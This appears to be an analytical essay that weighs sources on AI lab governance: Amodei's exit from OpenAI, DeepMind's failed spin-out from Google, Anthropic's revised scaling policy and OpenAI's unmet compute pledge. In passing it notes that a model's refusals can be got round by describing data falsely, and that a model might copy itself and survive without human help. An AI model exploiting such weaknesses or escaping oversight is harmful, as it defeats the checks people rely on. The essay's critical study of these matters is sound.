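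The notes are much less useful for judging motives. Amodei may have written down his boss's failings for years because he wanted an honest record, because he was preparing for a fight, or both. He chose what to write down, whoever assembled the collection selected from those notes, and the magazine quoted only a small part of the collection. A reader of those quotations has the same difficulty as Arthur Schlesinger, who quoted Robert Kennedy's words on bombing Cuba accurately without knowing what Kennedy was arguing for.

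Amodei's notes also can't show what anyone else wanted. He wrote that he once pressed Brockman on his priorities and that Brockman answered "money and power". Brockman disputes this. His own diary from about the same time contains the line "Financially what will take me to $1B", which makes the answer easier to believe. But he also wrote that he would be happy not to get rich from OpenAI "so long as no one else is". The diary is better evidence of Brockman's motives than Amodei's notes are, and it shows that he had not made up his mind.

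### What each company gains from its version

Anthropic's business depends partly on the story of its founding. Hagey reports that people there call the company the "healthy alternative" to other AI companies, and that Amodei has compared OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies. In February 2026 Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements that mocked OpenAI's plan to put ads in its chatbot. Fortune (2026) quotes the marketing writer Mark Ritson, who called it the first effective brand strategy in AI. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Michael Froman asked Amodei to answer the cynic who thinks "mission first" is "all marketing".

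OpenAI, by contrast, benefits from the account that Amodei left because he had lost a struggle for position, which makes the origin of Anthropic's claim to be the safer company much less impressive. Hagey writes that both companies were heading for the stock market, so it might matter which account investors believed.

Altman's comparative silence is hard to interpret for the same reason. Scott Galloway, a marketing professor whom Fortune also quotes, said that a market leader should not mention the competition, so Altman may have commercial reasons to say little about Amodei, whatever his opinion of him. Altman has said that he "mostly" trusts Anthropic as a company, which is more credible than an insult would be because it is generous to a rival.

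Amodei said that disagreements about safety were not enough to make him leave. This also looks like a concession, since it weakens the simplest version of Anthropic's story, but he paired it with a more damaging charge against Altman. Amodei made both claims after the New Yorker article had revealed his notes and after a public fight over military contracts, in which he had called OpenAI "mendacious" in a message to his staff. By then he had more reason to accuse Altman and less to gain from keeping quiet.

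### Which claims can be settled

The claims about the departure differ a good deal in how much support they have.

| Claim | Who supports or disputes it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Altman told Brockman and Sutskever that they could remove him | All three men | Accepted |
| Altman accused the Amodeis of working against him | Amodei's notes and Hagey; Altman confirms a milder version | Accepted, apart from the wording |
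| Amodei would not work with Brockman | Hagey; Sutskever's memo makes a stronger claim | Well supported, though Amodei's interviews leave it out |
| Amodei wanted to run all research | Sutskever, who says his knowledge was imprecise | One side only |
| Altman denied that the Microsoft provision existed | Amodei; Altman does not remember | One side only, but a colleague could confirm it |
| Altman professed concern about safety mainly to recruit people | Amodei hints at it | Motive; cannot be settled |
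| Amodei left mainly because he wanted to be in charge | Some of Altman's defenders call him a failed aspirant to Altman's job | Motive; cannot be settled |

### Safety or power

Safety and power may not be rival explanations, since someone who believes that AI could kill everyone will care who controls it. Amodei demanded to report directly to the board, perhaps because he wanted a bigger job, perhaps as a safeguard because he thought Altman had failed to keep an agreement to protect the charter, or perhaps for both reasons.

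Hao takes a similar view of the wider quarrel between people who wanted to slow AI down and people who wanted to speed it up. She writes that both camps claimed "a moral authority to keep AI development within the control of its adherents". By this argument, the fight over reporting lines was itself about safety, because the winners would have more say over what OpenAI built and released.

The argument seems right about the reporting lines, but it doesn't explain the whole quarrel. Being left out of a meeting with Obama had no obvious bearing on safety, and neither did getting as much publicity as Brockman. Other episodes are hard to explain by ambition. Hagey reports that Amodei considered quitting in 2017 when Brockman suggested selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, which include Russia and China. Amodei thought this was close to treason, and he had no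 promotion at stake. He also fought for the charter clause, which would have required OpenAI to help a competitor, and that would be odd if he mainly wanted to run OpenAI.

A better test would be whether Amodei would have stayed if OpenAI had given someone else he trusted power over safety, but none of these accounts mentions such an offer. We can't tell from his later career either, because founding Anthropic gave him both the safety programme he wanted and the top job. Anthropic's later changes to its safety policy are also poor evidence of what he wanted in 2020.

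The best evidence of what he was arguing for is a long memo from his final weeks at OpenAI. Hagey reports that it divided AI companies into "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, and "public-good" companies, which do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75 per cent public good and 25 per cent market. The memo shows that he was arguing about the purpose of an AI company before he had his own to promote. But he was already leaving, and some of the colleagues he hoped to persuade were probably deciding whether to go with him.

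## DeepMind's attempt to gain independence from Google: a participant, an outsider and a biographer with access

The founders of DeepMind, a London AI lab that Google bought in 2014, tried to make the whole lab independent, whereas Dario Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to start their own company. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would keep Google from having sole control of the AGI they hoped to build, and Google turned them down in 2021.

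DeepMind's talks with Google would have settled who had the power to stop a model, although they were not about any particular one. Three books cover the talks. Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who took part, published *The Coming Wave* in 2023. Parmy Olson, a journalist, reported from outside for *Supremacy* (2024), and Sebastian Mallaby wrote *The Infinity Machine* (2026) after long conversations with another co-founder, Demis Hassabis. Musk's lawsuit produced documents and sworn testimony about OpenAI, but no court case has done the same for these talks. Readers can therefore compare the three accounts with each other but have little independent evidence to check them against.

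### From the sale to the video call

Hassabis, Suleyman and Shane Legg founded DeepMind in 2010, when scientists who talked about AGI risked being laughed at. Olson described the sale and the talks in a 2024 interview with the podcast Keen On America. By her account, larger companies began offering DeepMind's researchers two or three times their salaries, and Hassabis realised he would need a rich investor or owner. The founders wanted any buyer to accept an ethics board with some independent members, which would have legal control of AGI once DeepMind had built it. Google agreed and paid about $650 million, but Olson said the board "never actually happened".

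Soon afterwards Google reorganised itself under a parent company, Alphabet, which allowed some of its ventures to become separate companies. Google told DeepMind's founders that DeepMind could do the same. The founders spent years with lawyers designing a new kind of company, and sought out former political leaders like Al Gore and Barack Obama for its board. They flew the entire staff to Scotland for a retreat and announced that DeepMind would become a separate organisation.

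Olson found that Google had signed a term sheet agreeing to give the new organisation $15 billion over ten years. A term sheet sets out the main points of a deal, usually without binding either side to complete it. During the pandemic, Google's executives told Hassabis that they would not let DeepMind go and would tie it more closely to the company.

Hassabis told staff on a video call in April 2021 that the attempt had failed. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) reproduces part of The Wall Street Journal's report from the following month. According to the post, Hassabis said an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. The founders had instead asked for outsiders who could overrule Google.

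Two years later Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its research group in California, to form Google DeepMind. In the new lab's announcement, Hassabis wrote that he had built "a fantastic partnership" with Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and two of his colleagues. Someone relying on such statements would probably not suspect that Hassabis had spent years trying to make DeepMind independent of Google.

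### Suleyman, who took part

*The Coming Wave*, which Suleyman wrote with Michael Bhaskar, is mainly an argument about AI and synthetic biology. A Publishers Weekly piece of the same title says the book includes anecdotes from his career. His larger theme is that inventors lose control of what they invent. In an extract published in *FROM THE PAGE*, Suleyman (2025) writes that the makers of the atomic bomb could no more prevent a nuclear war than Henry Ford could prevent a car accident.

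Suleyman treats the Google talks briefly, as a lesson in how hard it is to build a company that serves more than its shareholders. The founders proposed to turn DeepMind into what he calls a global interest company, with independent trustees as well as an ordinary board. Alphabet would get a licence to its technology. Lawyers worked on this for years, but the two sides never found terms that satisfied everyone. He concludes that companies tend to fall back on ordinary shareholder ownership because it is simple.

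Suleyman was very well placed to know what the founders wanted. He is a weaker witness to how the talks ended, because he had left DeepMind by then. According to Olson, who investigated the matter for the Journal, DeepMind hired a lawyer to look into allegations of bullying, and Suleyman lost his management position. He went on leave in 2019 and then became a vice-president at Google. He may have heard about the final refusal from people on either side, but he was no longer one of DeepMind's negotiators.

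When the book came out, he was running Inflection AI, a new company he had founded with the investor Reid Hoffman. Fast Company Middle East described him as having lived in Hassabis's shadow and now "stepping out". He had a reason to present himself as someone who had taken the risks of AI seriously from the start, and little reason to antagonize particular executives at Google. An explanation that blames the structure of companies suits both purposes, though it could also be right.

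Suleyman evidently did not tell his readers about the $15 billion term sheet in 2023, since Olson presented it as her own discovery a year later. Without the term sheet, the founders' plan can look like an idea that Google never took seriously. If Google signed it, the company had at one point accepted the plan at least in outline, and someone there later changed course.

### Olson, who reported from outside

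Press reports that agree with Olson's account in *Supremacy* do little to confirm it, because she broke the story herself. Keen On America notes that she was the first to report on DeepMind's attempt to spin out of Google, when she worked at the Journal. Other outlets followed her, including The Verge in an article copied as The Verge Today's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, also summarised the Journal's story.

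The 2021 report is still useful because she published it within weeks of the video call, while DeepMind's employees remembered what Hassabis had said and could have contradicted her. That makes it good evidence for when the talks ended and what he told the staff. Its account of the founders' aims is harder to judge because it is attributed to "people familiar with those plans". Those people might have been founders, lawyers or employees who had heard the presentation in Scotland.

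Her two versions also differ in emphasis, and the plan is less definite in the 2021 one. Singh mentions a partial spin-out as one of several options, and the Journal described a nonprofit-style structure "among other ideas". Google reportedly objected that independence made no sense after it had spent so much money on DeepMind. By 2024 Olson was describing a specific new organisation, which Google had first agreed to and then rejected.

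New reporting can explain the difference. Google may have agreed to the plan in one year and objected to it in another, and its executives may have disagreed throughout. The term sheet is the best evidence that Google agreed, but Olson didn't say in the interview whether she had read it or heard about it from someone who had. If she read it, she had a record from the time, and its terms would show which promises were binding. If a disappointed DeepMind employee described it to her, "Google signed" might overstate how far an unfinished negotiation had got.

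The sum is at least plausible. Mallaby has said that Google was putting nearly a billion dollars a year into DeepMind's research. Fifteen billion over ten years comes to $1.5 billion a year, a sensible figure for a lab that expected its computing bills to rise. The founders therefore seem to have wanted Google to keep funding an organisation it would no longer control, a request that an executive might understandably decline.

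Olson gives two main reasons for the failure. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, trusted Hassabis and gave him a lot of freedom, but when Page stepped down, Hassabis lost his link to the top. She also thinks that building AGI takes so much money that a big technology company will end up in control, whatever the founders intended, and she compares this to gravity. The first reason is a claim about particular people, which their e-mails could confirm or refute. The second is an interpretation, although what happened at OpenAI makes it attractive.

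When the host asked who at Google had ended the talks, she said she didn't know which executive it was and added, "I assume it was Sundar." That question matters most for a study of safety decisions, and someone who repeated her answer without the word "assume" could easily make her guess look like a fact.

Other parts of the interview show why an author's book is usually a better source than an interview about it. She dated the sale to 2015, a year late, and could not remember whether Hassabis had addressed the staff in 2020 or 2021. She also said the "vast majority" of people at DeepMind were very disappointed. The employees she spoke to knew that they and their friends were upset, but nobody seems to have surveyed the rest.

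She was only partly an outsider. She had been reporting on DeepMind for years, and at least one founder, Legg, was among her sources. He told her that the founders used to discuss AGI at Carluccio's, an Italian restaurant near University College London, because they did not feel able to talk about it at the college.

### How much access Mallaby had

Descriptions of Mallaby's access vary. The Council on Foreign Relations, the American think tank where he works, advertises *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026) as drawing on over thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis. His British publisher advertises "hundreds of hours of interviews", which could be misread as time with Hassabis alone, but the total also includes interviews with his inner circle, his critics and people at rival companies.

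The two descriptions are compatible. In the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript of a launch event, *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, Mallaby said he lost count after thirty hours with Hassabis and guessed the total was thirty-five. He also spoke to about a hundred other people over nearly four years. If each of them gave him two hours, Hassabis would account for only about 15 per cent of some 235 hours, though thirty-five hours is still a lot of time with the head of an AI company.

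The timing of the interviews matters more here than the number of hours. Beauhurst's *Book review: The Infinity Machine* (2026) dates the first conversations to late 2022, about a year and a half after Google had ended the talks. Mallaby therefore couldn't follow the negotiations as they happened. Hassabis described them to him from memory, after losing them and while still working for Google.

For events after 2022, Mallaby's access let him record what Hassabis thought before anyone knew how things would turn out. The best-known example is Hassabis's reaction to ChatGPT. Mallaby told the launch audience that he visited Hassabis right after its release and heard him say "this is war" and that OpenAI had "parked the tanks on our front lawn". LessWrong's *Book review: The Infinity Machine* quotes the book's version, in which Hassabis talks of "wartime" and tanks on the lawn five months later.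 Hassabis may have used the image twice. More probably, Mallaby was speaking without his notes and moved the remark closer to the event that inspired it, as John Dean often did, so the book is the better source.

### What access added

Mallaby devotes a chapter, "Project Mario", to DeepMind's attempt to leave Google. The book's catalogue entry lists 40 pages of references, so readers can check where he cites a source and where he relies on an interview.

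Mallaby's most useful addition comes from being able to question founders who had fallen out. His sources included Suleyman, whom the think tank calls Hassabis's "estranged cofounder". Olson writes about what "the founders" wanted, and Suleyman naturally writes about his own side as a group. The LessWrong reviewer learned from Mallaby's book that the founders differed. Suleyman was the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board, and the book raised the reviewer's opinion of him considerably.

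The claim that Suleyman cared most about the board deserves much more trust if Mallaby heard it from Hassabis, who would have been conceding a point to a rival, than if he heard it from Suleyman, who would have been praising himself. Whoever said it, the claim helps to explain the talks, because a founder who wanted outside control of AGI on principle might reject a compromise that a founder who mainly wanted freedom to do science would accept.

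Access also produced a second version of why DeepMind turned down Facebook. In Olson's version, Facebook offered $800 million, but Mark Zuckerberg refused the ethics board the founders asked for, so they took less money from Google, which accepted it. Their giving up as much as $150 million for the board is strong evidence that they meant what they said about safety.

Mallaby told the launch audience a different story. Google was already interested, and Hassabis went to dinner at Zuckerberg's house to put pressure on Google to move faster. Zuckerberg said AI was amazing. Hassabis then mentioned augmented reality and 3-D printing, and found that Zuckerberg thought they were amazing too. He decided Zuckerberg was not serious about AI. In this telling, Facebook was never much more than a bargaining tool, and Mallaby didn't mention the ethics board.

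Both stories may be true. Hassabis could have disliked Zuckerberg's answers at dinner while the two companies' negotiators were failing to agree on the board. But the stories support different conclusions. If DeepMind never really wanted to sell to Facebook, turning down its higher offer is weak evidence of how much money the founders would give up for safety. The dinner story presumably comes from Hassabis, and it makes him look clever. Zuckerberg's version and the letters in which Facebook made and withdrew its offer would be useful.

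### The price of access

The usual objection to a book like Mallaby's is that a writer who gets his detail by spending thirty-five hours with someone probably likes him by the end. The subject also gets to explain himself at length, while his opponents appear for a page or two. Hassabis could also use the conversations to attack competitors. According to the think tank's description, he lambasted Silicon Valley's leaders, and one of them, Sam Altman, did not speak to Mallaby.

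Mallaby said at the launch that he had let Hassabis read the text and comment on it, but had told him that the book was independent and warned, "I'm not promising to change a comma". A "full and frank discussion" followed. Mallaby had begun working this way with former Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan, who told him that the biography was not always positive but was accurate. Mallaby said Hassabis was "reasonably happy".

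These terms are better than giving the subject a veto. They can also improve a book, because Hassabis would have noticed wrong dates and scientific misunderstandings that nobody else could have corrected. But an author who is free to refuse every change may still make some after a long argument with someone he admires. Only the drafts would show whether Mallaby did, and he has an interest in presenting himself as independent.

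Reviewers disagree about how much the bargain limited the book. The British publisher quotes John Thornhill of the Financial Times, who called it "the most insightful portrait of Hassabis to date". Beauhurst's reviewer thought that the conversations were the most illuminating part but that some sides of Hassabis remained a mystery, "despite that access – or perhaps because of it and the conditions attached". The reviewer's example is his family life, which hardly matters for judging an AI company. Digitopoly's *Book review: The Infinite Machine* (2026) praises the book as an unusually rich insider account but says it sometimes approaches a topic without covering it. The reviewer's main complaint is about the coverage of how discoveries reach Google's products, a subject that would have required more access to Google and less to Hassabis.

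The spin-out chapter is a fair test of whether access softened the biography, because Hassabis had failed at something he cared about and still worked for Google when the book appeared. Mallaby still wrote about the episode at length, and said that Hassabis "didn't like it". His access also didn't stop him from giving Suleyman more credit for the ethics board, or from writing a line about the AI race that is awkward for Hassabis, who says he worries about the danger: "He was caught up in a terrifying capitalist contest. He relished it."

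However, Hassabis's dislike of the chapter is weaker evidence than it seems that it is harsh about his conduct. He might have objected because it made him look weak or naive, or because it would annoy Pichai. The story is also quite flattering, since it shows a scientist fighting for years to keep AGI out of one company's hands. Readers can't know whether the events that would hurt him most, such as a decision to give up the ethics board in exchange for more computers, never happened or whether nobody told Mallaby about them.

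Mallaby's sympathy is easier to see in what he says about Hassabis's motives. He writes that Hassabis's goal "is scientific enlightenment, not money or power". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis* repeats the line. Olson thinks that Hassabis wants prestige. She reports that he told his engineers they would measure success by winning two or three Nobel Prizes within ten years. Mallaby and Olson might well agree that he said this and still disagree about whether it showed a love of science or of prizes.

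At the launch, Mallaby said that Hassabis cared about safety "genuinely, sincerely", and traced this to a fairly religious upbringing. To show that he had not simply accepted Hassabis's own account, he told a story from a friend, a publisher with no technical training. The friend had met Hassabis while collecting his son from a birthday party and advised him to make two AI systems compete with each other. Hassabis, the leading expert on the subject, politely said it was a very good idea. Mallaby told the story partly as a joke. It is decent evidence that Hassabis is polite, but it has no bearing on what he would give up for safety.

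Olson, with less access, was not much harsher. She said some readers had found her "quite kind to the founders", and she does not think Hassabis or Altman meant harm. Hagey wrote her book on Altman with his cooperation, but it was not noticeably gentle about his firing. Access seems to affect how willing an author is to vouch for the subject's reasons more than whether the author prints an embarrassing event.

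### A seat at the table

Mallaby's sympathy also leads him to defend Hassabis in a way that later events can test. He asked the launch audience how to judge a man who calls AI dangerous and keeps making it more powerful. He argued that nothing would improve if Hassabis resigned and became a physics professor, so "staying at the table" might be legitimate. As an example of how Hassabis had used his position, Mallaby said that Hassabis had suggested the 2023 AI safety summit to Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister. Mallaby conceded that the summit produced no concrete result.

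The defence depends on Hassabis's influence inside Google, and he lost his main title five months after the book came out. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported in August that he was leaving as the unit's chief executive to become its chairman. Former executives of DeepMind and Google had also misjudged where he was heading, at least so far, when they told Olson in 2024 that he might become Google's next chief executive.

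Three unnamed DeepMind engineers told Fortune, for *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California and that the lab was losing some of its independence. One of them called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". A Google spokesperson described the change as an expanded role for Hassabis in science and long-term strategy. The engineers can report how the change looked to staff below Hassabis, but they may not know what he had asked for or what he can still veto.

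His new title shows the weakness of relying on his position, though it does not prove that he has lost influence over safety. DeepMind had its early freedom because Page trusted Hassabis, and that protection ended when Page left. The trustees the founders wanted would have kept their legal powers no matter who ran DeepMind or Google.

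## Promises about pausing and computing power: executives' interviews checked against later conduct

DeepMind's founders wanted trustees who could overrule Google and did not get them. Anthropic and OpenAI made written promises to the public, which were a weaker check. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling very powerful AI. People who knew that research team's work say OpenAI never kept the promise. Two months after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic promised to pause work on its models if its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew that promise in February 2026.

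Leaders of both companies gave long interviews during those years. These promises can be checked because they had dates attached, and OpenAI's also included a number, whereas most of what executives say on podcasts is too vague to check.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made its promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The first version defined AI Safety Levels, which set the safeguards a model would need based on its capabilities. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Firstpost, an Indian news site, quotes a commitment "to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

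The promise remained in the early revisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still describes the original policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risks acceptable.

Dario Amodei described the policy to Lex Fridman in November 2024 as an if-then rule. If tests showed that a model had a dangerous ability, stricter requirements would apply, and until then Anthropic would avoid raising false alarms about plainly harmless models. The company applied the rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, known as ASL-3, after its tests suggested that the model might help novices make biological weapons. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Time magazine that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

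Amodei's description therefore matched the company's conduct. But adding safeguards and releasing the model anyway is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping, and there is no known case of the policy forcing Anthropic to pause. Until February 2026, nobody outside the company could tell how it would behave if the policy did require a pause.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stricter safeguards are in the industry recommendations, and Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

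Anthropic calls its reason a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the careless developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research, which might leave the world less safe. The company adds that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve what it calls a highly capable model, currently defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor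 with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until it matches their standard.

That leaves out the race Anthropic says it expects, a close one in which at least one rival is careless or won't show its precautions. The old promise was most valuable in such a race, because a company that is far ahead, or whose rivals are all careful, loses much less by waiting.

Executives gave similar reasons in the press. Kaplan told Time that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models, and that promises binding only one company made little sense while its competitors raced ahead. Firstpost quotes the company as saying that governments had turned towards "AI competitiveness and economic growth" and that there had been little progress on safety in Washington.

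These statements are good evidence of the argument Anthropic wanted the public to accept, which is a serious one, but weaker evidence of everything that went into the decision. For instance, the explanation at the start of the policy doesn't mention money. A week after the change, The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* put Anthropic's revenue at roughly $19 billion a year, up from $14 billion a few weeks earlier. A pause would have cost the company far more than in 2023. That higher cost may not have influenced the decision, but interviews with the people who made it are not a reliable way to find out.

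### Whether a careful reader could have foreseen it

Amodei's interviews gave listeners reason to be wary of relying on any company's promise, including his. He told Fridman that he did not think companies could be trusted to keep to voluntary plans on their own, although he liked to think that Anthropic would. A year later, he said on 60 Minutes that he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies", as Fortune (2025) reported. Shortly before the policy changed, he told Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic was under immense commercial pressure and that its safety work made this harder to bear.

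Other passages made the policy sound firm. In the same answer to Fridman, Amodei said that Anthropic did everything it could to keep to its policy, and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to choose the company's directors, checked it. His if-then description also sounds firm. A listener would not have guessed from it that the company would drop a rule for dangerous models if a competitor's model became dangerous too, an exception that greatly weakens the rule.

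The policy documents gave clearer warning than the interviews did. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the October 2024 version that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections, because Anthropic's own models would then add little to the risk. The reasoning in version 3.0, published sixteen months later, is close to this.

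Anthropic had also been relaxing other parts of the policy. According to the changelog in version 3.0, the first version required stricter safety standards once a model showed a certain ability to copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would prompt more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, but would no longer trigger the stricter standard automatically, because Anthropic had stopped believing that such a model would need it. Anthropic also began evaluating its models every six months instead of every three. Both changes may have been sensible, but they showed that Anthropic was willing to revise a requirement before it became difficult to meet.

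A careful reader could therefore have predicted that Anthropic would not stop on its own while a reckless competitor overtook it. The timing was harder to predict, because under the footnote Anthropic would have loosened its safeguards once a competitor was creating the danger, but in 2026 it gave up the general promise without waiting for that.

Amodei has given many hours of interviews, so readers with hindsight can find passages that seem to foretell the outcome. If Anthropic had kept the promise, they could have quoted his remarks about the trust as proof of his resolve. A fairer test would be to give the interviews to readers who had never heard of version 3.0 and ask them to estimate the chance that the promise would last until 2027. Nobody seems to have done this.

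Amodei and Kaplan could have meant the promise in 2024 and changed their minds in 2026, and Anthropic announced the change openly, so none of this shows that they misled anyone. Interviews are best read against the version of the policy in force when the executive spoke. Anthropic lists three more versions between April and May 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) followed on 8 July.

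In his answer about voluntary plans, Amodei also mentioned companies that had promised a certain amount of computing power for safety and not provided it. He named no company and said it wasn't worth arguing over particular cases, but one well-known case already fitted his description.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to control superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than all humans combined. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute, or computing power, comes mostly from specialised chips that are expensive and in short supply. A research team without enough of them can't run its larger experiments.

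In March 2024 Altman told Fridman that safety would eventually be most of what the whole company thought about, rather than a job for a single team. Two months later Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI dissolved their safety team of about 25 people. Leike wrote publicly that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products".

Jeremy Kahn, a Fortune editor, then spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work, who all said the team never received anything close to the promised amount (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Teams at OpenAI could ask for extra chips between the quarterly budget meetings, but the company's leaders routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests. According to the sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati was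 among those who made the decisions. Neither responded to Kahn.

According to Tech Brew, Farrow and Marantz reported in The New Yorker in 2026 that the team got around 1 to 2 per cent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Their article agrees with Kahn's, but the team was so small that the two may well share some sources. Leike's posts are firsthand and carry his name, though the passages Kahn quotes don't include a number.

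Whether 1 or 2 per cent broke the promise depends on how to calculate the 20 per cent that OpenAI had promised. One of Kahn's sources said that the team never learned this, and gave three ways to read the figure.

| Reading of the promise | Share due in the first year | Would 1–2% have met it? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in each of the four years | 20% | No |
| 5% a year for four years | 5% | No |
| 1–2% a year for three years, then the bulk in the fourth | 1–2% | Yes, up to that point |

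The percentages may also refer to different totals. OpenAI promised a share of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, while the later figure may be a share of everything it had by 2024. If the company had doubled its supply between those dates, 2 per cent of the new total would be 4 per cent of the old one, which would still fall slightly short of the promise under the second reading.

Only the third reading would clear OpenAI, and few people probably understood the announcement that way. OpenAI also disbanded the team in the first year, so even if it had planned to provide most of the promised computing power at the end, the obvious recipient was gone. It could have given the computing power to other safety researchers, but when Farrow and Marantz asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing."

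Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after the board fight of November 2023, when Sutskever stopped coming to work and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start. If so, Sutskever's absence can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI was falling short even while he, one of its founders, ran the team.

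OpenAI's leaders have said little about the 20 per cent figure. The company did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Leike by thanking him and promising "rigorous testing", with more emphasis on models then in development and less on theories about future ones. Altman later told The New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". If the company had handed over the 20 per cent, it could easily have said so, though its silence doesn't prove that it didn't. Its records of which team used which chips would settle the matter.

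Even if everything Kahn's sources said is true, Altman's remark to Fridman wasn't false. He was predicting how the company would think at some later time, and no budget from early 2024 can disprove that. The remark also fits the approach he and Brockman described after Leike left. But because it was about the future, listeners couldn't have learned from it whether the Superalignment team was getting its chips that week.

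### Amodei's memo about OpenAI

Amodei was less careful about naming other companies when he wrote to his staff. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February the government cut Anthropic off and said it would label the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI announced a Pentagon agreement the same day. Within hours, Amodei sent his employees a 1,600-word memo, which The Information's *TITV Breaking News* (2026) presented on 4 March.

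In an interview that Friday night, Amodei said that Anthropic still wanted to work with the military if the work respected the company's limits, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO says he's sticking to AI "red lines"*. In the memo, he wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic because the company had not given money to Trump or offered him "dictator-style praise". He also called Altman's public statements "straight up lies" and described the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement as "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater".

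An outsider can check some of the memo:

- Amodei wrote that the agreement did too little to prevent surveillance. Altman soon conceded that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy". In *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI was adding explicit bans on domestic surveillance. This supports Amodei's complaint about the original text, though it doesn't show that Altman had lied about it.
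- He accused Altman of supporting Anthropic in public while undercutting it in private. OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) reports that Altman told his staff on Thursday evening that he was seeking a Pentagon deal, and said on television the next morning that he mostly trusted Anthropic. So he was negotiating while he praised his competitor, but he wasn't hiding the talks from his own employees.
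- He called OpenAI's employees "sort of a gullible bunch". In *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'*, Nolan (2026) notes that critics pointed out that many of them had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's position.
- He wrote that the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". He was in a position to know, but this is one side's account of a negotiation. A draft of the contract would confirm it.

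The technical part of the memo is probably the most useful for a study of safety. Amodei explained that a model lacks information about whether a human is supervising it, or whether the data it is analysing came from Americans. Someone can often get round its refusals by describing the data falsely. He was attacking OpenAI's safeguards, but Anthropic's models have the same weakness, which makes this passage more credible than the insults.

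On 5 March, Amodei apologised for the memo's tone but did not identify any statement in it as false. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) writes that he had written it within hours of the announcements on "a difficult day", that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views", and that it was out of date. He had strong reasons to apologise whatever he believed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo criticizing Trump* (2026) reports that the memo had put negotiations with the government in jeopardy, and according to Semafor, before the leak the White House had been looking for a way to calm the dispute.

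In *An interview with Dario Amodei*, which The Economist conducted around the same time, Amodei spoke of "unfortunate tensions" and hoped that the quarrel would lead to a wider debate including rival companies. He also said that Congress needed to "step up". The interview covers his views on regulation but contains very little about what he thought of Altman.

His low opinion of Altman's honesty seems to have been considered. Explaining why he left OpenAI in a 2025 interview, he had described the trouble with working for someone "who's not an honest person", The Decoder reported. He repeated the charge in public three months after the apology. The memo's account of why the government punished Anthropic seems less considered, because he wrote it in anger about events only hours old.

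The memo is a contemporaneous record of what Amodei told his staff that evening, but he may have exaggerated to them as well as to his interviewers. He was addressing more than 2,000 people, any of whom could leak the memo, and he was trying to persuade them. He wrote that he worried about Altman's version of events taking hold among OpenAI's employees, and he presumably wanted his own staff to feel that they had been right.

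### What an hour of conversation can reveal

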